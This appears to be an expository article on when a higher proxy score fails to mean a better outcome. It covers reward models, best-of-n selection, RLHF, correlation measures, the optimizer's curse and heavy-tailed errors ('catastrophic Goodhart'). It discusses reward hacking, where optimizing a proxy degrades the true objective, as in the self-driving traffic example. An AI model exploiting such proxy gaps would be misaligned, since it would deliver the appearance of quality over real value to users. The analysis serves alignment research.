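# When a higher proxy score does not mean a better outcome, and how to measure how far the ordering can be trusted

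## What a proxy score is, and three meanings of "tracks the true objective"

A proxy score is a number that people rank by or optimize in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly or often enough. Hiring committees count citations because there is no formula for how good a scientist is, and schools use test results as a proxy for learning. Machine learning relies heavily on proxies because a training algorithm needs a score for every output it tries, and careful human judgement is slow and expensive. A proxy can be a very good guide in ordinary cases and still be wrong at the top of the ranking, which is the part people mostly act on.

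OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a typical case. OpenAI wants its language models to give helpful answers, but someone has to read and check an answer carefully to find out how helpful it is. So OpenAI trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model can score any answer, including those no person will ever read, and OpenAI then optimizes for that score.

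Write G for the true value of an answer, meaning how good it is by the objective one cares about, and M for its proxy score. If both are on one scale, the error is X = M − G, and so

M = G + X.

An answer worth 6 that the reward model scores at 8 has an error of +2. The equation holds for any two numbers, so it is informative only when combined with assumptions about X, such as how large it tends to be, whether it depends on G, and how often it takes extreme values. These assumptions apply to a particular population of candidates, usually the reference distribution. For a language model, this is the distribution of answers it gives before any selection or training on the proxy.

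### How people use the score

The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI found that even best-of-4 significantly increased human preference for answers from WebGPT, a system that browses the web to answer questions, and that best-of-64 beat the version it had trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model itself. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes how developers start from a pretrained language model, fit a reward model to data from human annotators, and then train the language model towards answers with higher reward. The training maximizes the average of the reward M minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β sets how strictly drift is penalized.

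KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as P puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, keeping only answers from the top 1% of the reference distribution gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

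For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 for n = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound, though much of the literature had treated it as exact. For a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true divergence when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws, as is normal with long texts.

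Best-of-n is a mild form of optimization because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures this kind of fall in the true objective.

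### Three claims

Someone who says that a reward model tracks helpfulness may mean any of these:

- (a) Over the reference distribution, M and G correlate.
- (b) The average of G rises with M everywhere on the scale.
- (c) Of two given answers, the one with the higher score is better.

If the higher-scored answer is better in every pair, average quality must rise with the score, and if average quality rises everywhere with the score, the two must be positively correlated. But a positive correlation doesn't guarantee that the average rises everywhere, and even if it does, the higher-scored answer may be worse in some pairs.

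Researchers also tend to define a proxy by correlation. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) starts from the same definition. One of Laidlaw's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow. When the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a fair proxy for commuting time. When the researchers trained the cars on speed alone, the correlation broke down and commutes got worse than under the base policy. Stricter definitions of a proxy exclude nearly everything. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, an earlier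 attempt to define an "unhackable" proxy admitted only rescaled copies of the true reward.

Three statistics are commonly used to measure the correlation. Pearson correlation is the covariance of M and G divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it measures how nearly the points lie on a straight line. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes that if the error X is independent of the true value G, Pearson correlation equals 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of X divided by the variance of G. For example, an error with half the standard deviation of the true value gives a correlation of 0.89. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the candidates, not on the distances between them. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that the proxy score puts in the right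 order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

### A high correlation with a bad top 1%

Suppose a hundred answers have proxy scores from 1 to 100, one at each score. The true value equals the score for every answer except the one that scores 100, which has a true value of 0, perhaps because it is fluent and confident but made up.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations over the hundred answers are both 0.94, and 4,851 of the 4,950 possible pairs (98%) are in the right order. But the average true value does not always rise with the score, because it drops from 99 to 0 at the last step.

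As n grows, best-of-n is more likely to reach that last step. The chance of drawing the worthless answer at least once is 1% with one draw, 10% with 10 draws (repeats allowed) and 63% with 100. The average true value of the selected answer is 49.5 with one random draw, about 82 with the best of 10, and about 36 with the best of 100, which is worse than no selection. The correlation of 0.94 is correct for the reference distribution, but selection moves the answers away from that distribution.

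To handle the general problem, El-Mhamdi and Hoang compute the correlation only among candidates in the top fraction of proxy scores and examine how it changes as that fraction shrinks. It can fall to zero or below even when the overall correlation is high. In their easiest case, which is a mild failure, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error is independent of them and exponentially distributed. Up to a score of 1, a higher score means a better answer on average. Past 1, further differences in score come from the error, so an answer that scores 3 is no better on average than one that scores 2.

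The ordering can also fail below the highest scores. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which the true value is normally distributed with variance 1, and the proxy adds or subtracts 10 with equal probability. The correlation is positive, about 0.10. But an answer that scores 8 is almost certainly worth −2 with 10 added, and one that scores −8 is almost certainly worth 2 with 10 subtracted, so the lower-scoring answer is almost certainly better. Someone who knew the distribution of the error could correct nearly all of it. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that choosing the highest score discards plenty of information the score contains about the true value.

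### A rising average with the wrong winner

If the error shrinks to plus or minus 2, again by coin toss, and the true values are spread evenly over a long range of whole numbers, the average true value rises by one with each point of score, except near the ends of that range. This fully satisfies claim (b). For example, an answer that scores 7 is worth 5 or 9, so 7 on average, and an answer that scores 8 is worth 6 or 10, so 8 on average.

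But if you pick one answer with each score, the higher-scored one is worse in one case out of four (6 against 9). Once the score gap reaches 4, the higher-scored answer is never worse, though at a gap of exactly 4 the two may tie. A rising average makes the higher-scored answer the better bet, but how good a bet depends on the size of the gap relative to the size of the error. If the errors are normally distributed, you can calculate pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in the right order, from the correlation alone.

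A small ranking shows how little the usual statistics reveal about the one decision that often matters. The proxy score swaps the best two of six answers and gets everything else right:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by true value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank by proxy score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

With no ties, Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an answer's two ranks. Two answers are off by one rank each, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. Fourteen of the fifteen pairs are in the right order, so Kendall correlation is 13/15, or 0.87. But someone who takes the top answer gets B, the wrong one. If the proxy score had swapped E and F instead, these figures would be the same and the top answer would be right.

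### Light and heavy tails

A very high M can come from a very high G, from a very high X, or from some of both. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how fast extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

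The difference matters because M is the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities, the true value and the error. Kwa and colleagues point out that when such a sum is extremely large, the most likely explanation is one extreme value and one ordinary one, rather than two equally large ones. If the error has a much heavier tail than the true value, an extremely high score most likely belongs to an ordinary answer with an extremely large error.

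### Goodhart's law

The general warning about proxies is much older than reward models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the warning its best-known form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

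Neither sentence contains a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a high error, so the winner is usually worse than its score, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: at extreme scores the relation that people observed in ordinary cases no longer holds, as with a wind gauge in a storm beyond its design limits.
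- Causal: someone acts on the proxy and the goal does not follow, because the correlation was not causal in the right way, as when a person carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: other people have goals of their own and work on the proxy, as do the agents modelled by Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, who manipulate the data that a prediction model uses to judge them.

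Only the regressional kind is unavoidable with an inexact measure, and in its simplest form it does the least damage to the ordering. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as the true value plus normally distributed noise. If the true value is also normally distributed and the noise is independent of it, a higher score still means a higher average true value, however high the score. The top scorer's true value will tend to be lower than its score, but it is still the best pick. The worthless answer that scored highest of the hundred is closer to the extremal kind. Demski and Garrabrant expect the four kinds to appear in roughly this order as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They warn against assuming that fixing one kind fixes the others.

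There are four views on when to trust a higher score. The first is that the highest-scoring option is still the best one available, because average true value rises with the score under fairly ordinary assumptions. The second is that heavy-tailed errors can make the highest scores almost uninformative about true value, even when error and true value are independent. The third is that errors depend on what a system optimizes, so measurements taken before optimization are a poor guide to what happens after it. Proponents of this view criticize the independence assumption, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops. The fourth is that ranking accuracy is the wrong test for a reward used in training, even if it is useful for picking one answer from a list.

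## The case for choosing the highest score

Suppose you have to choose one of ten answers and know only a proxy score for each. The case for taking the highest score is that, under fairly ordinary assumptions, every other choice is worse on average. People who make this case accept that the top scorer often isn't the best answer and is usually worse than its score indicates, but they deny that either fact is a reason to choose differently.

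The mathematics is simplest when M and G are jointly normal, meaning that each of them, and any weighted sum of them, follows a normal distribution. This is true, for example, when the true values and the errors are both normal and independent of each other. The two means, the two standard deviations and the correlation r then fully determine how M and G are related.

### How often the higher score belongs to the better candidate

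If we draw two candidates at random and subtract one from the other, we get a difference in score, ΔM, and a difference in true value, ΔG. The score orders the pair correctly when ΔM and ΔG have the same sign. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is still r, because subtracting an independent candidate doubles both variances and the covariance.

To find the chance that the signs differ, imagine a random point in a plane, with every direction from the origin equally likely. Draw two arrows of length 1 from the origin, at an angle θ whose cosine is r. If the point's coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, its distance along the first arrow behaves like ΔM (in standard deviations), and its distance along the second behaves like ΔG. The signs differ only if the point lies ahead of the origin along one arrow and behind it along the other. This happens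 in two wedges, each with angle θ, so the chance is 2θ/2π, or arccos(r)/π. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) calls this Sheppard's formula. Since arccos(r) = π/2 − arcsin(r), the chance that the signs agree is

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

At a correlation of 0.5, the proxy ranks 67% of pairs correctly, a modest improvement on a coin toss. At 0.9, it still ranks about one pair in seven incorrectly.

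Rose Baker (2026), in *Psychometric Tests*, derives the same formula for exams and questionnaires. She starts from a test's reliability R, the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the errors are independent of the true values, R is the square of r, so her formula has arcsin(√R) where the one above has arcsin(r). A common rule of thumb is that a test's estimated reliability should be at least 0.7. At a reliability of exactly 0.7, Baker's formula gives an 82% chance that the test ranks the better of two people first.

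### How much a score gap is worth

In practice you can see how far apart the two scores are. Let δ be the score gap in standard deviations of M. A candidate whose score is m standard deviations above average has a true value that is, on average, r·m standard deviations above average, with a variance of 1 − r² around that. Between two candidates, the true values therefore differ by rδ on average, with a variance of 2(1 − r²). The chance that the higher-scored one is better is

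accuracy at gap δ = Φ(rδ/√(2(1 − r²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Correlation r | Two random candidates | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 52% | 58% | 66% | 79% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 53% | 64% | 76% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 56% | 77% | 93% | over 99% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 69% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

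When two scores nearly tie, even an excellent proxy picks the better answer only slightly more than half the time. The expected gain from taking the higher score is also small. At r = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in score corresponds to an expected difference of 0.09 standard deviations in true value. If the lower-scored answer is cheaper or shorter, that could easily be reason enough to take it.

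The formula contains the gap but not the scores themselves, so under joint normality a gap of 1 between two outstanding candidates is as informative as a gap of 1 between two mediocre ones. Much of the case for following the score at the top of the ranking depends on something like this strong property.

However, gaps near the top tend to be small. Among 10 scores from a normal distribution, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest 1.00, according to the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. With a correlation of r = 0.9 between score and outcome, that gap of 0.54 gives the winner a 78% chance of being better than the runner-up. With 100 candidates, the typical gap between first and second is about 0.36, and the chance falls to 70%.

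You can also fix the true difference between two people and calculate how often the better one gets the higher score. Baker gives this probability as Φ(d√R/√(2(1 − R))) when their true values differ by d standard deviations. Here the error has variance A = (1 − R)/R when the true values have variance 1. (Her text misprints this in one place as R/(1 − R).) At r = 0.9, or R = 0.81, a candidate who is truly better by one standard deviation gets the higher score 93% of the time.

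### Why the top scorer is often not the best

The tennis players with the fastest serves are good but not the very best, and the tallest basketball players aren't the greatest. Gregory Lewis discusses this pattern in his essay *Why the tails come apart*. One explanation is that too much of a useful trait can be harmful, as when a very tall player loses agility. Lewis thinks that such trade-offs are common but that the pattern is too widespread for them to explain all of it, so he offers an explanation that doesn't require them.

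In his toy model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If 10 people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and 500 are three above, the ten are richer on average, because they are just as conscientious as the others on the whole. But about 11 of the 500 should also be at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and probably none of the ten will be. Each of those 11 has a total of at least 3 + 2 = 5, compared with 4 for someone in the smaller group with average conscientiousness. So the richest person probably comes from the larger group, even though someone picked at random from the smaller group has higher expected wealth.

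If you plot correlated data with the proxy score on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical axis, the points usually form an ellipse. An ellipse has no corner at its upper end, so the rightmost point, which is the top scorer, is different from the highest point, which is the best candidate.

With two candidates, the probability that the top scorer is truly the best is the pairwise accuracy. With more, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates this probability by simulation. For the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best, the correlation between proxy and outcome must be 0.425 with 3 candidates, 0.783 with 10 and 0.910 with 100. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance drops to about half at around 70 candidates. As the number of candidates grows, the leaders get closer together while the errors stay the same size, so a small error is enough to change which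 one comes first.

As the number of candidates n grows, the chance that the top scorer is the best candidate falls to zero for any correlation r below 1 between score and outcome. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes this chance as approaching 1/n, the chance of picking the best candidate at random, but that is too pessimistic. In its own simulation of a weak correlation (about 0.25, judging by the first figure), the top scorer is the best 58% of the time with 2 candidates, 18% with 10 and 11% with 20. Random choice would give 50%, 10% and 5%, so the ratio between the two chances grows with n. For normal distributions, the top scorer's chance falls roughly as n to the power −(1 − r)/(1 + r), ignoring logarithmic factors. At r = 0.9 that exponent is only about −0.05, so the chance falls very slowly.

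Tail dependence is the share of candidates above a cutoff on one variable that are also above the equivalent cutoff on the other, as the cutoff becomes ever more extreme. Kondo, Saito and Taniguchi (2012), in *Asymptotic tail dependence of the normal copula*, note that tail dependence is zero for jointly normal variables, as it is for independent ones. So if score and outcome are jointly normal, the share of the highest-scoring candidates that are also among the best approaches zero as the cutoff rises, however high the correlation short of 1.

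The overlap is still considerable at the cutoffs people use in practice. Baker gives a formula for the chance that someone who is truly in the top 5% also scores in the top 5%. The second column below shows this chance, calculated from the formula, and the third shows the average true value of everyone who scores in the top 5%, in standard deviations above the population average.

| Correlation r | Chance that a true top-5% candidate scores in the top 5% | Average true value of the top 5% by score |
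|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.03 |
| 0.7 | 39% | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 64% | 1.86 |
| 0.99 | 88% | 2.04 |
| 1 | 100% | 2.06 |

Baker suggests that a test should find at least 80% of the people in the top group, the usual standard for the power of a statistical test, and she reads from her graph that this requires a reliability of at least 0.9. Her formula gives only 74% at that reliability, and reaching 80% requires about 0.94, which is a correlation of 0.97. The test finds a smaller share of the top group when the cutoff is stricter. At a correlation of 0.9, it finds 86% of the top half, 64% of the top 5% and about 54% of the top 1%.

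The results in the third column are much more encouraging than those in the second. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 misses three quarters of the top group but still delivers half of the improvement that a perfect proxy would. A proxy with correlation r delivers a fraction r of the possible improvement, because the average true value at each score is r times as far from the mean as the score is. At a correlation of 0.5, the wrongly selected candidates have an average true value about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, which is well below the top-5% cutoff of 1.64 but better than a random pick.

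The same is true of the single top scorer. Its expected true value is r times the expected maximum of n normal draws, so at r = 0.9 it is 1.39 standard deviations above average with 10 candidates, 2.26 with 100 and 2.92 with 1,000. The pick keeps improving as candidates are added, even though it is less likely to be the best one. With 100 candidates, it is on average 0.25 standard deviations worse than the true best. Judging proxies by whether their top scorer is the best candidate would eventually rule out all of them, since even one with a correlation of 0.9999 will fail that test if there are enough candidates.

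Lewis applies the argument to charities. The charity you rate highest is probably not the best one, but you don't know which one is, so "your best bet remains your estimate."

### Why the winner disappoints

If you expect the top scorer to be as good as its score, you will be disappointed on average, even when none of the scores is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper about decision analysis, where a consultant might estimate the value of several projects. They define a project's true value as the result of an analysis with unlimited time and money. The consultant's estimates come from a much cheaper study and contain errors.

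*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate is 0 plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option and believes its estimate will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment is 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

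All the options in this example were equally good, so nobody made a bad decision. The only mistake was to believe the winning estimate. Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on his statistics blog. He writes that the optimizer isn't choosing badly, but that a naive estimate of the choice's outcome is too optimistic. The effect has the same structure as the winner's curse in auctions and tenders, where the contractor with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives slow checkout lanes and disappointing online purchases as everyday examples.

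Ben-Haim gives a short proof that needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. Let M* and G* be the score and true value of the candidate you pick, and let M′ and G′ be those of the truly best candidate. Then

M* − G* ≥ M* − G′ ≥ M′ − G′.

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than G′, and the second holds because no candidate has a higher score than M*. If the scores are unbiased, M′ − G′ averages zero, so M* − G* averages at least zero.

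The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with a unit of noise. The disappointment figures in the 2006 paper were wrong for every Δ above zero because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, give the right ones:

| Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
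|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original figure at Δ = 1 was 0.22, less than half the correct value. So the curse can be substantial even when the choice is right three times out of four.

Errors that the candidates share do less harm. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil there is. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good, but the comparison between them may still be fair. If all the errors are identical, the top scorer is certainly the best, and choosing it adds no disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler expect positive correlation between errors to reduce the disappointment and negative correlation to increase it.

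### Shrinking each score toward the average

The remedy is to estimate a candidate's true value as the average true value of candidates with the same score, rather than as the score itself. This requires a prior, meaning the distribution of true values we assume before seeing any scores.

Let the prior be normal with mean μ and variance τ², and let each score be the true value plus an independent normal error with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value g, given a score m, is proportional to

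exp(−(g − μ)²/2τ²) · exp(−(m − g)²/2σ²).

The first factor favours values near the prior mean and the second favours values near the score. The product is again a normal curve, and its peak is also its mean. To find it, set the derivative of the combined exponent to zero, which gives (g − μ)/τ² = (m − g)/σ². Solving for g gives the adjusted score:

μ + R(m − μ), where R = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

R is the reliability. If half of the variance in scores comes from error and the mean is 0, a score of 3 is adjusted to 1.5. In the example with three worthless options, the true values don't vary, so R is 0 and every adjusted score is 0, which is each option's true value.

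This adjustment removes the curse. The adjusted score is the average true value of candidates with that score, and if you choose using only the scores, the winner's true value will also equal its adjusted score on average.

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the key idea "conceptually very simple," but Ben-Haim objects that someone still has to supply the distributions. A wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. For example, if the true reliability is 0.5 and you assume 0.8, you will expect 2.4 from a candidate that scores 3, when such candidates average 1.5. Smith and Winkler and, independently, Gelman and two colleagues used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the prior as uncertain and estimates it from the whole set of scores. For instance, if the scores have a variance of 4 and you know that error contributes 3, the true values must have a variance of about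 1. The result also depends on the normal prior, which shrinks all scores by the same factor. Heavy-tailed true values would require a different rule.

When every candidate has the same prior mean and the same reliability, the adjustment can't change their order, because it multiplies every score's distance from the mean by the same positive number. The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice, although its expected outcome is lower than its score suggests.

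When reliabilities differ, adjusting the scores can change their order. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, a score of 3 on a measure with a reliability of 0.3 is adjusted to 0.9, while a score of 2 on a measure with a reliability of 0.8 is adjusted to 1.6. The candidate with the lower raw score is therefore the better choice, with a 77% chance of having the higher true value. Different prior means can also reverse the order. At a reliability of 0.5, a score of 3 from a group that averages 0 is adjusted to 1.5, while a score of 2.5 from a group that averages 2 is adjusted to 2.25.

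The problem is worse if you don't know which scores are unreliable. Suppose half the candidates have scores with a reliability of 0.9 and the other half have scores with a reliability of 0.1, with the same prior as before. Candidates who score 2 have an average true value of 0.80, but those who score 3 average only 0.48. A reliable measure rarely produces a score of 3, so 92% of the candidates at that score come from the unreliable half. The average true value falls even though every distribution within each half is normal.

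When error is purely regressional, meaning that it comes only from selecting on an inexact measure, Garrabrant recommends choosing the option with the largest proxy value and looking for proxies that correlate more tightly with the goal. If you also need to forecast the winner's true value, you can calculate the expected value if you know how the proxy relates to the goal. Otherwise, you can pick the winner with one proxy and estimate its value with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first's. The second proxy played no part in the choice, so its errors still average zero for the winner. Researchers do the same when they hold back some of their data for a final test.

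### What the argument assumes

Joint normality simplifies the formulas, but weaker assumptions ensure that the average true value never falls as the score rises. It is enough for the errors to be independent of true value and for the logarithm of their density f to be concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. Normal, exponential and uniform errors all qualify. For any two possible true values, g and a higher one, g′, the ratio f(m − g′)/f(m − g) then never falls as the score m rises, so a higher score never shifts the odds toward the lower value. The average true value therefore never falls either, whatever the distribution of true values.

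But it can level off, as it did past a score of 1 in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with exponential errors. The condition on f also rules out the errors of plus or minus 10 in Demski and Garrabrant's example and the mixture of reliable and unreliable scores above.

So the case for choosing the highest score needs these assumptions:

- The errors aren't heavy-tailed.
- The errors are independent of true value. If the worst answers also tend to get the most flattering errors, a higher score can mean a worse answer.
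- The candidates come from the population in which someone measured the correlation. Picking one of ten existing answers satisfies this, but training a model to produce high-scoring answers may not.
- The scores are equally reliable and the candidates have the same prior mean, or you know the differences and adjust for them before ranking.
- You care about average true value. Someone who has to avoid a disaster might reasonably prefer a candidate with a lower adjusted score and less uncertainty around it.

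## The case that heavy-tailed errors make high scores uninformative

The argument for taking the highest score depends on errors not being heavy-tailed. If errors are heavy-tailed and true values have lighter tails, selecting more strictly can eventually undo all the gains from selection. The candidates with the highest scores are then hardly better, on average, than candidates picked at random. This can happen even if the errors are independent of true value.

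### What happens as the threshold rises

Kwa and colleagues study what happens when we keep every candidate that scores at least t and then raise t. They assume that the true value G and the error X are independent and that G has a finite mean. They then prove two theorems about the average true value of the remaining candidates.

This average grows without limit if

- G has no upper bound, and
- P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

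It returns to the average of the whole population if

- X is subexponential, meaning that P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, and
- t^p · P(G > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Normal errors meet the condition in the first theorem. Subexponential distributions, which include power laws and lognormals, are a slightly narrower class than heavy-tailed ones. The limit is 2 because either of the two errors could be the extreme one that makes the sum huge.

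The last condition says how much lighter the tail of G must be. A candidate can also reach the threshold through true value alone, and it then adds at least about t to the total. Such candidates drop out of the average only if they are rarer than huge errors by more than a factor of t. (If true values have the heavier tail, the outcome can be the opposite.)

Exponential errors fall between the two theorems, because P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) stays constant. If G is standard normal and the errors are exponential with rate λ, the average true value levels off at λ.

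Kwa and colleagues call the return to the population average "catastrophic Goodhart." The name is a little misleading, because selection loses its entire benefit but leaves the outcome no worse than it would be without selection.

### Why the tail decides the outcome

Suppose a candidate passes if its score, which is its true worth plus an error, exceeds 10. A candidate worth 0 needs an error above 10, and a candidate worth 1 needs an error above 9. If the errors are normal with variance 3, the better candidate is 26 times as likely to pass. A Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom also has variance 3, but its tails follow a power law. With these errors, the better candidate is only 1.36 times as likely to pass. If the threshold is 100, the better candidate is more than 10¹⁴ times as likely to pass with normal errors, but only 1.03 times as likely with Student-t errors.

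The proof for light tails uses the growing advantage. For any value v, a candidate worth less than v needs an error above t − v to pass the threshold t, while one worth more than v + 1 can pass with an error of t − v − 1. As t rises, the larger errors become vanishingly rare relative to the smaller ones, so among the candidates that pass, those worth more than v + 1 eventually far outnumber those worth less than v. The few below v can't lower the average much, because selection also favours the better ones among them. Since this holds for every v, the average value of the candidates that pass grows without bound as t rises.

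The proof for heavy tails uses the shrinking advantage. The average true value above the threshold is a weighted average over all the original candidates, in which a candidate worth g has weight P(X ≥ t − g)/P(X ≥ t). If every weight were 1, this would be the population average. Kwa and colleagues choose a distance h that grows slowly with t and split the true values into four ranges:

- Below −h: few candidates are this bad, and their weights are less than 1.
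- From −h to h: this range contains nearly all candidates, and their weights are close to 1 because the tail of X hardly changes over so short a distance.
- From h to t − h: the true value and the error would both have to be fairly large, which is much less likely than a single huge error.
- Above t − h: the true value nearly reaches the threshold alone, which is rare because G has the lighter tail.

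In the limit, only the candidates between −h and h matter, and selection hardly distinguishes between them.

### Two proxies with the same correlation

Let the true value G be standard normal, and let the error X be independent of G with variance 3. The correlation between the proxy score M and the true value is then 0.5, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Integration by parts shows that the average true value when M exceeds a threshold t is the probability density of M at t divided by P(M > t). The table uses this formula to compare normal errors with Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom).

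| Candidates kept | Share kept, normal errors | Average G, normal errors | Share kept, Student-t errors | Average G, Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M above 2 | 16% | 0.76 | 11% | 0.91 |
| M above 4 | 2.3% | 1.19 | 1.9% | 0.77 |
| M above 6 | 0.13% | 1.64 | 0.54% | 0.52 |
| M above 10 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2.59 | 1 in 890 | 0.30 |
| M above 20 | 1 in 10²³ | 5.05 | 1 in 7,200 | 0.15 |

With normal errors, the average true value of the candidates kept is roughly a quarter of the threshold once the threshold is high. With Student-t errors, the average peaks at about 0.93 for a threshold of 2.5, which keeps the top 7% of candidates. At high thresholds it is roughly 3 divided by the threshold, so it falls toward zero as the threshold rises.

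A score above 10 is far rarer with normal errors, so part of the difference in that row comes from stricter selection. But a large gap remains when we select the same share of candidates in both cases. The top 1 in 890 average 1.67 with normal errors and 0.30 with Student-t errors.

Under mild selection, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better one. Half of the Student-t errors lie within 0.76 of zero, compared with 1.17 for normal errors of the same variance. Much of the Student-t variance comes from a few enormous errors, which do little harm until selection is strict enough for them to largely determine which candidates are kept. Someone who compared the proxies by keeping the top 10% of candidates would therefore prefer the one that fails under stricter selection.

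Kwa and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave the true values a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, which makes the correlation between proxy score and true value 0.89. With normal errors, the winner's true value kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it peaked at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of six combinations, and much later in the sixth. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection achieved almost nothing at any n.

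### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model, also with independent errors, but study the correlation between M and G, rather than averages, among the top fraction α of candidates by score. They call it a weak Goodhart's law if this correlation goes to zero as α shrinks, and a strong one if it becomes negative.

When true values and errors are both normally distributed, the law is very weak. If ε² is the ratio of the error's variance to the true value's, the correlation in the top group is roughly 1/(ε√(2 ln(1/α))), which falls toward zero extremely slowly as α approaches zero.

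Selection can still work when the correlation among the top scorers is near zero. In the example with normal errors, the correlation among candidates that score above 10 is 0.10, yet their average true value is 2.59 standard deviations above the population average. Their scores lie close together while their true values still vary a lot, so the score helps little in identifying the best of them, though it was very useful for finding the group.

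The strong form appears with power-law errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain that, under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass the threshold, the further its error tends to exceed that minimum. Suppose the density of the error falls as x⁻⁴, so that errors above any large x average 1.5x, and let the threshold be 10. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its error and score both average 15. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and if it passes, its error averages 13.5 and its score 14.5. Among the candidates that pass, the worse one therefore tends to have the higher score.

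El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that maximizing the score then becomes harmful to the goal. This is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' result, in which candidates end up no worse than average, because the harm is a decline from an earlier peak. In the example, the candidate worth 1 is still 1.37 times as likely to pass as the candidate worth 0, so the group that passes is better on average than the population. But the highest scorers in that group are not its best members, and raising the threshold loses some of what selection had gained.

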